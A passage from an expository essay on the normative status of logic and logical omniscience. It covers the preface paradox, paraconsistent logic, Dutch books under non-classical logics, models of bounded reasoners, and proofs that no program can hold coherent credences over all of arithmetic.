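MacFarlane's own reply is that the author has two real obligations, to respect logic and to admit fallibility, and cannot meet both. According to the encyclopedia, it is better to avoid such a deadlock if possible, and one way is to weaken "ought" to "has a reason", which other reasons can outweigh. Other defenders of consistency argue from the aim of belief. Beliefs ought to be true, and an inconsistent set is certain to contain a false one. That is correct, but to become consistent the author would exchange a set certain to contain at least one false belief for a set that probably contains more of them.

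Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency matters in itself, and suggests that caring about it apart from the evidence is a fetish for "psychic tidiness". He thinks people who believe what their evidence supports will be consistent anyway. The preface paradox is a problem for this claim, since an author's evidence can support each statement in a book and also support the belief that at least one of them is false.

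Therefore, unless belief requires certainty, even an ideal agent's full beliefs need not always be consistent. The example does not challenge the requirement that credences be coherent. It also does not challenge the rule against believing both a claim and its direct negation, because coherent credences cannot put both above one half.

### Contradictions that do not spread

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim, a rule known as explosion. Suppose a shop is both open and not open. Since it is open, the statement "the shop is open or Paris is in Spain" is true. But the shop is not open, so Paris is in Spain. The same argument works for any other claim.

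People with inconsistent beliefs should not believe everything, but under Harman's distinction between logic and reasoning, this is no reason to reject explosion. Someone who notices a contradiction can revise a belief instead of accepting everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic* cite a 2016 paper in which Steinberger criticises the argument against explosion on similar grounds, as depending on an untenable view of how logic governs belief. The logician Koji Tanaka concludes instead that anyone who rejects explosion should also reject Harman's separation of logic from reasoning.

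A better reason for rejecting explosion comes from sentences such as "This sentence is not true", known as the liar. Ordinarily, a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says, so the liar is true exactly when it is not true. Classical logic derives a contradiction from this and then, by explosion, every other sentence. Graham Priest concludes that the liar is both true and false. The view that some contradictions are true is called dialetheism, and if it is right, an agent sometimes ought to have inconsistent beliefs.

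Logics without explosion are called paraconsistent. In Priest's Logic of Paradox, a sentence can be true, false or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are. Let p be both true and false, and let q be simply false. Then p and not-p are each at least true but q is not, so explosion fails. The argument about Paris breaks down at the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q.

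Losing that step is a serious drawback, because people use it all the time. In the earlier example, Ben used it to infer that Ann was at the concert, since she was not at the museum. A follower of Priest can still rely on it where there is no reason to suspect a true contradiction, but can no longer treat it as a law of logic.

### Which laws could a reasoner give up?

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no statement, including the laws of logic, is immune to revision. The usual support for this view comes from the history of geometry. Before general relativity, most people could not imagine any experience that would make it rational to give up Euclid's geometry as a description of space, but physicists later gave it up. Hilary Putnam, who had defended a version of Quine's view, argued that quantum mechanics requires a change of logic.

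In *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth* (1978), Putnam stood by that argument but claimed that it could never be rational to give up one very weak law, that not every statement is both true and false. Euclid's geometry had seemed impossible to revise because nobody had yet thought of the physical theory that would replace it. But anyone can already describe what would replace Putnam's law. The replacement would consist of every statement together with its negation, so it would predict that Putnam's hand has five fingers, that it does not, and that it has seven. Someone might accept the words "every statement is both true and false" and refuse to apply them to any particular statement, but Putnam dismissed this as playing verbal games.

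The argument is convincing, but the law it supports is very weak. Priest can accept the argument, since a paraconsistent logic is meant to let some contradictions be true without making them all true. Putnam's law implies that no mind, however advanced, could rationally believe everything, but it does not rule out rationally believing a contradiction.

In *The unrevisability of logic* (2021), Thomas Hofweber argues that it is never rational, by one's own standards, to replace one's own logic. If a friend urges him to stop inferring p from "not not-p", a step that intuitionist logicians reject, he can defend the step with a proof. Suppose "not not-p" is true. Then not not-p, so p, so "p" is true. The step therefore never leads from truth to falsehood. The proof uses the rule it defends, but it has no premises, and Hofweber thinks that nothing the friend could offer would outweigh it.

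Field holds that once someone has proposed a reasonable alternative to a rule, the rule can no longer be used to defend itself. Hofweber replies that most of what people believe would then be undermined, since philosophers have suggested alternatives to nearly all of it. He deals with the liar paradox by keeping the rules and giving up the assumption that a valid rule can have no exceptions.

Hofweber notes that the argument also works from many other starting points. Two reasoners with different logics could each be right, by their own standards, to keep the logic they have. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect a superhuman reasoner to share the logic humans use.

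### Bets under another logic

Whether an agent loses a bet depends on the rule for when it pays, so a bookmaker can't settle which logic is right by bankrupting whoever uses the wrong one. Jeremy Steeger makes the payoff rule explicit in *Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017). A valuation gives each claim the credence, from 0 to 1, that would be ideal if the world were a certain way, and a ticket on the claim pays that amount. The logic determines which valuations are permitted. Write B(φ) for the agent's credence in a claim φ, V(φ) for its value, and s for the size of the bet, with negative sizes for tickets the agent sells. The agent is open to a Dutch book if, for some finite set of bets, the sum of s × (V(φ) − B(φ)) is below zero on every permitted valuation.

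Kühr and Mundici (2007), in *De Finetti theorem and Borel states in [0, 1]-valued algebraic logic*, proved which credences are safe. The convex hull of the valuations is the set of all their weighted averages, and closing it adds whatever those averages approach as a limit. Provided that the set of valuations already contains its own limits, an agent's credences are safe from Dutch books exactly when they lie in this closed convex hull. If every claim is simply true or simply false, this is de Finetti's theorem again. If the logic allows other possibilities, the safe credences change, as they do for a claim A and its negation:

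| What the logic allows | Possible payments on A and on not-A | Safe credences in A and not-A |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is true | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Add up to 1 |
| Both may be true | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Add up to 1 or more |
| Neither may be true | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | Add up to 1 or less |

Under classical rules, someone with credence 0.6 in the liar sentence and 0.6 in its negation is open to the same Dutch book as the buyer of the rain tickets. If the tickets on the liar and its negation might both pay, no Dutch book exists, because the two credences are a weighted average of the payoffs in the three possible outcomes, with weight 0.4 on only the first ticket paying, 0.4 on only the second paying, and 0.2 on both paying. Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 would still be open to a Dutch book, since at least one ticket is sure to pay.

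Even choosing a logic does not determine how much each ticket pays. If a ticket on a claim that is both true and false paid only half, the third outcome would be (0.5, 0.5), and the safe credences would have to add up to 1 again. For quantum systems, Steeger uses the possible states as valuations. He proves that, in finite dimensions, the safe credences are then exactly the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns.

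Betting arguments therefore determine what counts as coherent only once we have a logic and a scheme of payments, so we cannot use them to choose the logic. A dialetheist with credence 0.6 in the liar sentence and 0.6 in its negation loses money only to a bookmaker who refuses to pay on both tickets, and the two disagree about whether both should pay. But dialetheists do not expect it to both rain and not rain, so they have the same reason as everyone else to avoid credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain.

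### Achilles and the tortoise

If bets give no reason to prefer one logic to another, a reasoner might wonder whether it needs to accept any rule at all. Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), which Harman retells, is about a reasoner who tries to accept none. The tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The tortoise still does not accept Z. So Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts D as well, but still not Z, and the list of premises grows without end.

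A common moral is that logic must contain rules as well as truths. Harman objects that merely agreeing to a rule would not help the tortoise either, since it could accept "From A and B, infer Z" and still not infer Z. It lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion. Harman adds that this readiness need not have anything to do with logic in particular, since someone who sees dark clouds and expects rain has it too.

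A reasoner that treated every rule as optional would be stuck like Carroll's tortoise. Before using a rule, it would have to conclude that it should, and reaching that conclusion would require another rule. Greater intelligence would not help if it only meant accepting more premises faster. The reasoner could not even decide to change its logic, because that decision is also a conclusion. It can question any particular rule while relying on others, but it cannot suspend them all at once. This does not settle which rules it has to keep. Even a reasoner that accepted all of Priest's rules would be stuck if it never used them.

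## Logical omniscience and logics for limited knowers

In the standard mathematical model of knowledge, agents have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. They are as strange as Carroll's tortoise, which accepts premises but never draws a conclusion from them. Since the 1960s, logicians have been trying to describe an agent between these extremes, one that reasons correctly but has not yet drawn every conclusion.

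### How the standard model makes agents omniscient

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced the model in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In it, an agent knows a claim exactly when the claim is true in every world the agent still considers possible. A possible world is a complete way things could be. At first, Ann is at the museum in some of the worlds Ben considers possible and at the concert in the others. When he learns that she is not at the museum, he rules out the museum worlds. She is at the concert in all the remaining worlds, so he knows that she is there.

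The definition works well here, but it makes every agent logically omniscient. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, sets out the argument, which for a single premise has four steps:

1. Suppose an agent knows p, and p entails q.
2. By the definition, p is true in every world the agent considers possible.
3. Since p entails q, no possible world makes p true and q false. So q is also true in every world the agent considers possible.
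4. By the definition again, the agent knows q.

This argument applies however hard it is to see that p entails q. It also applies to any number of premises, and to the truths of logic, because they hold in all possible worlds. Anyone who knew the rules of chess would therefore know a perfect strategy, and anyone who could read a 600-digit number would know its prime factors. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) use chess and the factoring of very large numbers as their standard examples of what real agents cannot do.

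The probability axioms lead to the same result, because they require credence 1 in every logical truth and, if p entails q, at least as much credence in q as in p. In terms of possible worlds, an agent's credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds where the claim is true, and q is true in every world where p is true. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, therefore treat the demand for coherent credences as an assumption of logical omniscience.

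Hintikka saw the problem in 1962 but defended his rules. Suppose a man knows some premises and says he does not know whether q. Hintikka thought it would be irrational for him to keep saying so if somebody could show him, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from those premises. On this view, the rules describe which denials of knowledge a person can defend. Roderick Chisholm replied that "indefensible" was an odd word for such a denial, since the denial may be true. He thought the fault, if any, was the man's failure to draw the conclusion.

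Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, finds a deeper problem with Hintikka's defence. If the defence depends on which arguments a person would accept, it does not support the rules, because some sentences are too long for anyone to read and an intuitionist rejects some classical proofs. If it depends only on whether a proof exists, it restates the principle Hintikka was trying to defend, that the agent counts as knowing q because q follows.

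### Simplification, ideal or mistake

In 1991 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what could justify describing real people as logically omniscient. He objected to treating omniscience as a harmless simplification, like a physicist's frictionless plane, because a theory can ignore friction only if it isn't about friction. A theory of knowledge ought to explain calculation, argument and deliberation, among other things, and an agent that already knows everything that follows from what it knows has no use for them.

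Omniscience might instead be an ideal that reasoners should try to approach, though people with limited capacities do nothing wrong by ignoring remote consequences of their beliefs, and a description of an agent without limits may be a poor guide to what they should do. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires omniscience, and that our everyday judgements about who is rational support this requirement, although they seem to count against it. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, calls this view indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational" and proposes norms for the process of reasoning instead. Part of the conflict disappears if omniscience is, in Steinberger's terms, a standard for evaluation rather than a directive.

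The remaining possibility is that the model is wrong about what belief is. One alternative is that people believe only the sentences stored in their minds. They would then not be logically omniscient, but they would also lack many ordinary beliefs. For example, almost everyone believes that no elephant has walked on the Moon, but very few people have ever stored that sentence. If we also count everything that follows from the stored sentences as beliefs, people are logically omniscient again.

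Stalnaker thought that what matters is whether a person can access the information when acting, and that this depends on the task. Most people need some time to find the prime factors of 1,591, but if asked whether the factors are 37 and 43, they can say yes after one multiplication. The second question makes the same information much easier to access.

### Beliefs in fragments

Stalnaker had already suggested, in 1984, that people's beliefs are divided into several fragments rather than forming a single body, and that each fragment has its own set of possible worlds and guides different actions. David Lewis gave an example from his life in Princeton. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions and had never put all three together, so he did not notice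 the contradiction, let alone infer everything from it.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed the idea by listing the information an agent has available for each task it might face. In one of their examples, someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" can immediately confirm that "dreamt" is one, so the information is available for the yes-or-no question but not for the open-ended one.

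Fragments explain why people fail to combine their beliefs, but they do not explain ignorance of what follows from a single belief. If a fragment is a set of possible worlds and p holds in all of them, then so does everything that p entails. Every truth of logic also holds in every fragment. Stalnaker answered that people who seem not to know a theorem are ignorant about language, because they do not know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, thinks this strategy has serious problems. One difficulty is that somebody may know, in a single fragment, what all the symbols mean and that the axioms are true. Those facts together entail that the sentence is true, so the model again implies that the person knows it.

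Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) describes the same gap in probability theory, where the standard account treats all of an agent's information as instantly accessible. A realistic account would drop this assumption, preferably without supposing that the information takes the form of sentences. Schwarz doubts that there must be a simple, systematic way to do this.

Some gaps in knowledge may not come from slow thinking. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) set out to explain why knowledge is not closed under logic for arbitrary agents. Their reasons include fragmentation, the possibility that new information undermines what an agent has learned, and the fact that two logically equivalent sentences can be about different topics.

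### What the agent has thought of

In Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1987 model, an agent implicitly believes every sentence that is true in all the worlds it considers possible. The agent also has an awareness set, which contains the sentences it has in mind. Its explicit beliefs are the implicit beliefs that are in this set.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example of Stalnaker's that shows what awareness can explain. King William III of England, who died in 1702, knew that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to a longer claim, that England could avoid a war with France and either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with it. But William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew the longer claim. If his awareness set lacks sentences about nuclear war, he believes the shorter claim explicitly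 and the longer one only implicitly.

The mathematician who was unsure of the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 is a different case, because that mathematician understood every word of it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo count someone as ignorant whether p if that person cannot grasp p's topic, or considers it possible that p is true and also possible that p is false. A logical truth holds in every possible world, so under this definition anyone who grasps its topic is not ignorant of it, however long its shortest proof is.

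Fagin and Halpern's sets are more flexible, since a modeller can leave the Riemann hypothesis off the mathematician's list. But the modeller could also include "Ann is at the concert and it is raining" and leave off "it is raining". Nothing in the definition makes one omission more reasonable than the other. We can add requirements, such as awareness of every part of a sentence on the list, but Artemov and Kuznets find that the agent typically remains either too close to omniscience or too irrational.

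### Worlds that only look possible

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, he called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and proposed that agents also consider worlds that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. A theorem can be false in one of these impossible worlds, and an agent that has not ruled out that world does not know the theorem. This proposal leaves Hintikka's definition of knowledge unchanged.

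Hintikka needed contradictions subtle enough for a competent logician to miss, and Veikko Rantala gave a precise version of them in his "urn models". In Jago's description, one evaluates a sentence about "every" or "some" object by drawing objects from an urn, once for each nested "every" or "some". The urn's contents stay fixed in an ordinary world but may change between draws in an impossible one.

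Suppose an urn contains a red ball and a blue ball. Anyone who draws a ball puts it back, but the blue ball disappears before the third draw. "There is a blue ball" is true, since it takes only one draw. "Whichever ball comes first, and whichever comes second, there is a blue ball" is false, because it takes three draws and the blue ball is gone by the third. In ordinary logic the two sentences are equivalent. An agent that never considers more than two draws cannot tell this urn from a normal one, so it can know the first sentence without knowing the second.

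The number of draws makes some truths seem harder than they are and others seem easier. Most people see immediately that the two sentences about the blue ball are equivalent. But changing the urn doesn't affect "and", "or" and "not", so agents in these models still know every truth that depends only on those words, including some that are very hard to check.

Later models let other parts of logic fail. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, compare two kinds. In some, any set of sentences can be a world, however absurd. An agent can then believe p without believing q for any p and q, so it need not draw even the simplest conclusion. In others, every impossible world obeys a weaker logic, such as a paraconsistent one. The agent is then omniscient about the weaker logic, which is no more realistic than being omniscient about classical logic. A computer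 program that searches for classical proofs, for example, uses full classical logic and falls short of omniscience because it has limited time.

### A chain of easy steps

Requiring agents to know only the easy consequences of what they know still makes them logically omniscient. Suppose a theorem has a proof of 1,000 lines, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one simple rule. An agent that knows the axioms and always takes each easy step will know every line in turn, including the theorem on line 1,000. The same argument works for a proof with a billion lines. But if the agent may miss easy steps, nothing in the model shows that it can reason at all. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, calls this a double challenge, because a model has to avoid omniscience without giving up competence.

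Artemov and Kuznets show that weakening the standard rules does little to solve the problem of logical omniscience. One of these rules gives an agent knowledge of every theorem. In the system they examine, an agent that instead starts with only the axioms and modus ponens still ends up knowing exactly the same theorems. The only difference is that it takes longer to derive that the agent knows them.

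Bjerring proved a version of the dilemma for worlds. He calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if applying one rule once is enough to produce a sentence and its negation, and subtly inconsistent if it takes more work. A competent agent should rule out every blatantly inconsistent world but might overlook a subtle inconsistency. Bjerring's theorem is that no collection of worlds can meet three conditions together:

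- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world settles every question, by containing either a sentence or its negation.
- No world is blatantly inconsistent.

An example shows why. Suppose a world contains these four sentences:

- The museum is open.
- Ann has the evening off.
- If the museum is open, then if Ann has the evening off, she is there.
- Ann is not at the museum.

Deriving a contradiction from the four sentences takes two uses of modus ponens, so they are only subtly inconsistent. But the world must also contain either the conditional "If Ann has the evening off, she is at the museum" or its negation. If it contains the conditional, one step from "Ann has the evening off" gives "Ann is at the museum", which contradicts the last sentence. If it contains the negation, one step from the first and third sentences gives the conditional, which contradicts the negation. Either way,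 the world is blatantly inconsistent. In a longer proof, the world must contain each line or its negation, so at some point it contains the premises of a simple step and the negation of its conclusion.

One response is to allow worlds that leave some questions open. A world could then contain the four sentences about Ann and nothing about the conditional. However, an agent that considered this world possible would miss an easy step, because it would not know the conditional even if it knew the first and third sentences. We could require each world to contain the easy consequences of its sentences, but Bjerring and Skipper show that each world would then contain all their consequences, by the same chain as before.

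In another reply, from 2013, Mark Jago accepts that every agent short of omniscience overlooks some easy consequence, but holds that it is never determinate which one. He compares this to a row of colour samples that changes gradually from red to orange, where nobody can say which sample is the last red one. On this view, we can never properly accuse an agent of missing a particular easy step.

Bjerring and Skipper answer by describing a very simple machine. It believes only p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and it can apply modus ponens only once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it does not believe, so there is nothing vague about what it has overlooked. Jago's comparison is more plausible for people, whose beliefs nobody can list, but a general theory has to cover the machine as well.

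### Counting the steps

The machine that does not yet believe p₂ can still say yes as soon as someone asks about it, because the question prompts the inference. Bjerring and Skipper conclude that competence is an ability to infer easy consequences, and that an agent can have it without having already inferred them all. Similarly, a shopper with ten pounds can buy any one item priced at ten pounds or less, but not all of them. Easy steps lead to omniscience only if the agent has taken every one.

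The logician Ho Ngoc Duc had built a logic around this idea. In the standard model, an agent that knows p and knows "if p then q" also knows q. In Duc's logic, such an agent can come to know q after some effort, but it might never make the effort. Artemov and Kuznets object that "some effort" could mean a few seconds of thought or a billion years, so the logic cannot distinguish the difficulty of noughts and crosses from that of chess. Duc later proposed counting the steps of reasoning, but left that project unfinished.

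Bjerring and Skipper count the steps of reasoning. They choose a set of rules and a number n, the most steps the agent can easily take. Their worlds may be genuinely possible, or may be arbitrary incomplete or inconsistent sets of sentences. A world can be extended by adding sentences that follow from it by at most n applications of the rules. The agent can come to believe q in n steps if every world it considers possible can be extended to one that contains q. Genuinely possible worlds need no additions, because they already contain all their consequences.

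Bjerring and Skipper prove that the numbers of reasoning steps add up. If an agent can come to believe p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can come to believe q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, where the last step is modus ponens. An agent that can take no steps can infer nothing new. If the rules are complete, then as the number of steps it can take grows without limit, the beliefs it can infer approach those it already has in the standard model.

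This approach fits the claim that no intelligence is exempt from logic. A more capable agent has a larger n or more rules, but each step it takes is valid for every other agent too. The most powerful reasoner would be logically omniscient only in the sense that it could eventually infer every consequence of what it knows.

However, finding a proof can take far more work than carrying out its steps, because the agent also has to find the right ones. If ten inferences are available at every stage, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) ten-step chains. An agent that can apply ten rules per second might need decades to find a particular ten-step proof by trying them all. Artemov and Kuznets criticize Duc on similar grounds, since knowledge within n steps is only what an agent can reach if it chooses a good strategy.

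Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque, who work on knowledge in AI, count only the kind of step that makes reasoning slow, which is dividing a question into cases. At level 0, their agent can only use known facts to cross out alternatives, as Ben did when he inferred that Ann was at the concert because she was not at the museum. It may do this any number of times, because crossing out is fast even with many facts. At level 1, it may also divide one question into two cases. Suppose it knows "Ann is at the concert or it is raining" and "Ann is at the concert or it is not raining". It can't cross out any of these alternatives, because it doesn't know that any of them is false. But it can consider rain and no rain separately, find that Ann is at the concert in both cases, and conclude that she is there. Each extra level allows another division, which can double the number of cases.

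This logic avoids the dilemma because the agent always takes every crossing-out step, but such steps alone do not lead to every theorem. The logic's weakness is that an agent at level 0 misses the conclusion about Ann and the rain, which most people would find easy.

The repairs differ in how they treat the rules of inference. Awareness sets and impossible worlds drop rules, so an agent can know both premises of modus ponens and be unable, within the model, to reach the conclusion. Fragmentation keeps the rules inside each fragment but does not let the agent combine beliefs from different fragments. The logics of Duc and of Bjerring and Skipper keep the rules but limit how far the agent has applied them. Lakemeyer and Levesque let the agent cross out ruled-out alternatives without limit but restrict how much it can reason by cases.

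Some newer work measures the resources that reasoning uses instead of counting steps. In Solaki's *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021), each step of deduction takes cognitive effort, and the agent can keep reasoning only while it has enough resources left. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) allows for many kinds of resource, including time, energy and security clearance. Its algebra has one operation for combining resources and another for choosing between them. For a robot exploring a network of paths, the first operation adds the battery charge that two trips need, and the second takes the smaller of two charges.

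Majer and colleagues attach these resource requirements to evidence rather than to deduction. In their model, resources that are enough to establish a claim are also enough to establish every weaker claim. A robot with enough charge to discover a fact about the network therefore needs no more charge to establish all the logical consequences of that fact. Majer and colleagues mention that hard mathematical proofs can take substantial resources, but their model represents a claim by the set of states in which it is true, and all mathematical truths are true in the same states. So the Riemann hypothesis, if true, would take the same resources as "it is raining or it is not". Their algebra improves on a single number n, but to describe limited reasoners, someone would have to apply it to steps of inference, just as Solaki assigns effort to those steps.

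### Does everything the agent knows have a short proof?

Artemov and Kuznets treat omniscience as a matter of degree and propose a test for it. A logic passes the weak test if, for every valid statement of the form "the agent knows F", F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of the length of that statement. It passes the strong test if a program can also construct the proof from the statement in polynomial time. On their view, a report of knowledge should contain enough information to show how the agent could have got it. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem does not help anyone know that it is true, but the proof of the Four Colour Theorem in the proof assistant Coq contains enough information for another computer to verify the theorem.

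Standard logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both tests. In these logics the agent knows every truth of logic, and "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. They could therefore pass the weak test only if every truth that depends just on "and", "or" and "not" had a proof not much longer than itself. Artemov and Kuznets show that this would make NP equal to co-NP, which means that whenever a problem's "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, its "no" answers have them too. Passing the strong test would make P equal to NP, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Neither equality has been proved or disproved, but complexity theorists generally assume that both are false. Adding Duc's "after some effort" doesn't help, because it lengthens the statement by the same few symbols however much effort the agent needs.

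The results improve as the statement carries more information about the proof:

| What the statement includes | Result |
|---|---|
| F alone | Fails both tests, unless NP equals co-NP |
| The number of steps | Passes the weak test if the length of a proof is its number of lines |
| The number of steps and how they fit together | Passes the weak test even if the length of a proof is its number of symbols |
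| All of this, and which axioms the proof uses | Passes the strong test |

The logic in the last row belongs to a family called justification logics, in which statements of knowledge include the agent's reasons. Given the axioms and the structure of the proof, a program can fill in the remaining lines without searching, but only because someone has already done the search and recorded the result.

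None of these logics has to give up a rule of classical reasoning, so the test supports the view that limited agents need a record of effort more than a weaker logic. But the test only compares the length of a proof with the length of a statement, without limiting either. For the step-counting logic, Artemov and Kuznets count a statement containing the number n as n symbols longer, as if the number were written in tally marks. A logic can therefore pass the test and still contain the statement that an agent knows a perfect strategy for chess, if that statement is long enough relative to its proof.

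## What no computer can check or satisfy

No program can have coherent credences about every sentence of arithmetic, however long it runs. So even if a limited agent can use the same rules of inference as an unlimited one, more time or computing power will not let it comply with the rules in full. A program can always check whether credences in a finite list of simpler claims are coherent, but every known method is far too slow in the worst cases.

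### No program is coherent about all of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms, and a sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms has credence 1 in every theorem and 0 in every refutable sentence.

Suppose a program could compute such credences for every sentence. A second program, the sorter, could then take any sentence, find its credence to within 0.1, and print "high" if the result was above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The sorter would always halt. It would print "high" for every theorem and "low" for every refutable sentence, and it doesn't matter what it would print for the rest. But no such sorter can exist:

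1. For any program X, arithmetic can express the claim that X, given its own text as input, prints "low" and halts. If X does so, the claim is a theorem, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. If X prints "high" and halts, the claim is refutable for the same reason.
2. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program X, forms the claim about X from step 1, and prints whatever the sorter prints for that claim.
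3. Give D its own text. If D prints "low", the claim about D is a theorem, so the sorter must have printed "high", and D with it. If D prints "high", the claim is refutable, so the sorter must have printed "low", and D with it.

Both cases are contradictory, and D has to print one answer or the other if the sorter always halts. So there is no sorter, and no program that computes the credences. (The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent.)

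The proof allows unlimited time and memory, so faster hardware does not help. Learning more mathematics does not help either, because the same proof works for any longer list of axioms that is consistent and that a program can generate.

An agent that is only nearly coherent, with credences never more than 0.4 away from a coherent set, still has credence of at least 0.6 in every theorem and at most 0.4 in every refutable sentence. Somebody could therefore use it to build a sorter that tells the two apart, and the same is true for any margin below 0.5. A program that has credence 0.5 in every sentence is never off by more than 0.5, so no program has a smaller worst error than this one, which makes no attempt to reason. Most programs that search for proofs would still do much better on the sentences people ask about.

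A finite agent only ever has finitely many credences, but this does not remove the problem. For any finite list of sentences, some program prints coherent credences, if only because a programmer could happen to type in the right answers. But no general method can produce the right answers for every list, because it would also work for lists of one sentence and would therefore be a sorter. A more powerful agent can be coherent about a longer list, but any finite agent that is certain of the axioms and will give a credence in whatever sentence it meets must be incoherent somewhere. Only an idealised agent, which can settle questions that no program can, avoids this.

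In pure logic, which has no axioms about numbers, a computer can have coherent credences, but only if it rules out some consistent descriptions of the world. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) shows that if a logically omniscient agent keeps every such description open, its beliefs about sentences with "every" and "some" are not computable. A dogmatic agent could instead be certain that exactly one object exists and decide what that object is like. It could then work out whether any sentence was true by considering that object, and its credences, all 0 or 1, would be coherent. This method fails in arithmetic because the axioms require infinitely many numbers.

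### Certainty about truths and about theorems

In a series of papers beginning in 1956, Putnam set two conditions for a logic of scientific evidence. Its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible enough to serve as the design for a learning machine. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these conditions conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

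The conflict is worst if the agent must be certain of every arithmetical truth. This demands more than certainty about theorems, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some truths of arithmetic do not follow from the axioms. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can even define such credences. Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. For example, a formula can define the set of programs that never halt, although no program can list them all. But if a formula defined these credences, another formula could define "has credence 1", and so define truth in arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that this is impossible, because it would allow a liar sentence in arithmetic, which would be true exactly when it was not.

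Many probability theories include a rule, due to Haim Gaifman, that leads back to the same problem. It says that the credence that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one number up to n has it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, then for every n a calculation proves that there is no counterexample up to n, so a coherent agent has credence 0 that there is one. The limit of these credences is also 0, so the rule requires the agent to have credence 1 in the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, a calculation proves that some number is a counterexample, so the agent's credence in the conjecture must be 0. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to every sentence of arithmetic, showing that under Gaifman's rule, an agent required to be certain of every theorem must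 also be certain of every truth of arithmetic.

In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed avoiding the problem by defining the credences only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that the agent then has no definable credences about arithmetic, though having them was the reason for using a richer language. They also reject as "draconian" limiting the agent to sentences about numbers below some stated bound, which a program can check one by one.

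### Credences that a program can only approach

Mercier and colleagues show that a program can approach a suitable set of credences in the limit if the agent has to be certain only of theorems and need not follow Gaifman's rule. They build on a method that goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation.

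No program can always determine whether a contradiction exists, but a program can provisionally accept every sentence and revise its answers as it searches for proofs. When it finds a contradiction, it replaces the sentence at fault with its negation and provisionally accepts all the later sentences again. The answer for the nth sentence can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,023 times for the tenth, so every answer eventually stops changing. The final answers, with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, are coherent, and averaging several such sets gives credences between 0 and 1. But an answer may change fewer times than this limit, and the program cannot always determine whether it has made the last change.

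Mercier and colleagues prove that this is the best a program can do. No program can produce, for every sentence, a rising series of minimum values that approaches the credence. The credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a rising minimum for the negation gives a falling maximum for the sentence. A program with such minimums for every sentence could therefore approach each credence from both sides and so compute it, but these credences are not computable.

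They consider credences of this kind useless to finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know roughly how fast their estimates improve with more data, and no such rate is available for these credences. Calling them useless seems too harsh when a program's provisional answers are often right. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to assign probabilities to sentences day by day, in an attempt to make the provisional values good enough to use.

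### Is a finite list of credences coherent?

A computer can, however, check whether a finite list of claims is consistent if the claims are built from simple propositions with "and", "or" and "not". These propositions have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so a program can try them all. The remaining question is how long the check takes.

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the credences in such a list are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over the combinations gives each claim its stated credence. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain, 0.5 that it will be windy and 0.3 that it will be both. To show that these credences are coherent, it is enough to give one distribution that fits them, such as 0.3 for rain with wind, 0.3 for rain without wind, 0.2 for wind without rain and 0.2 for neither.

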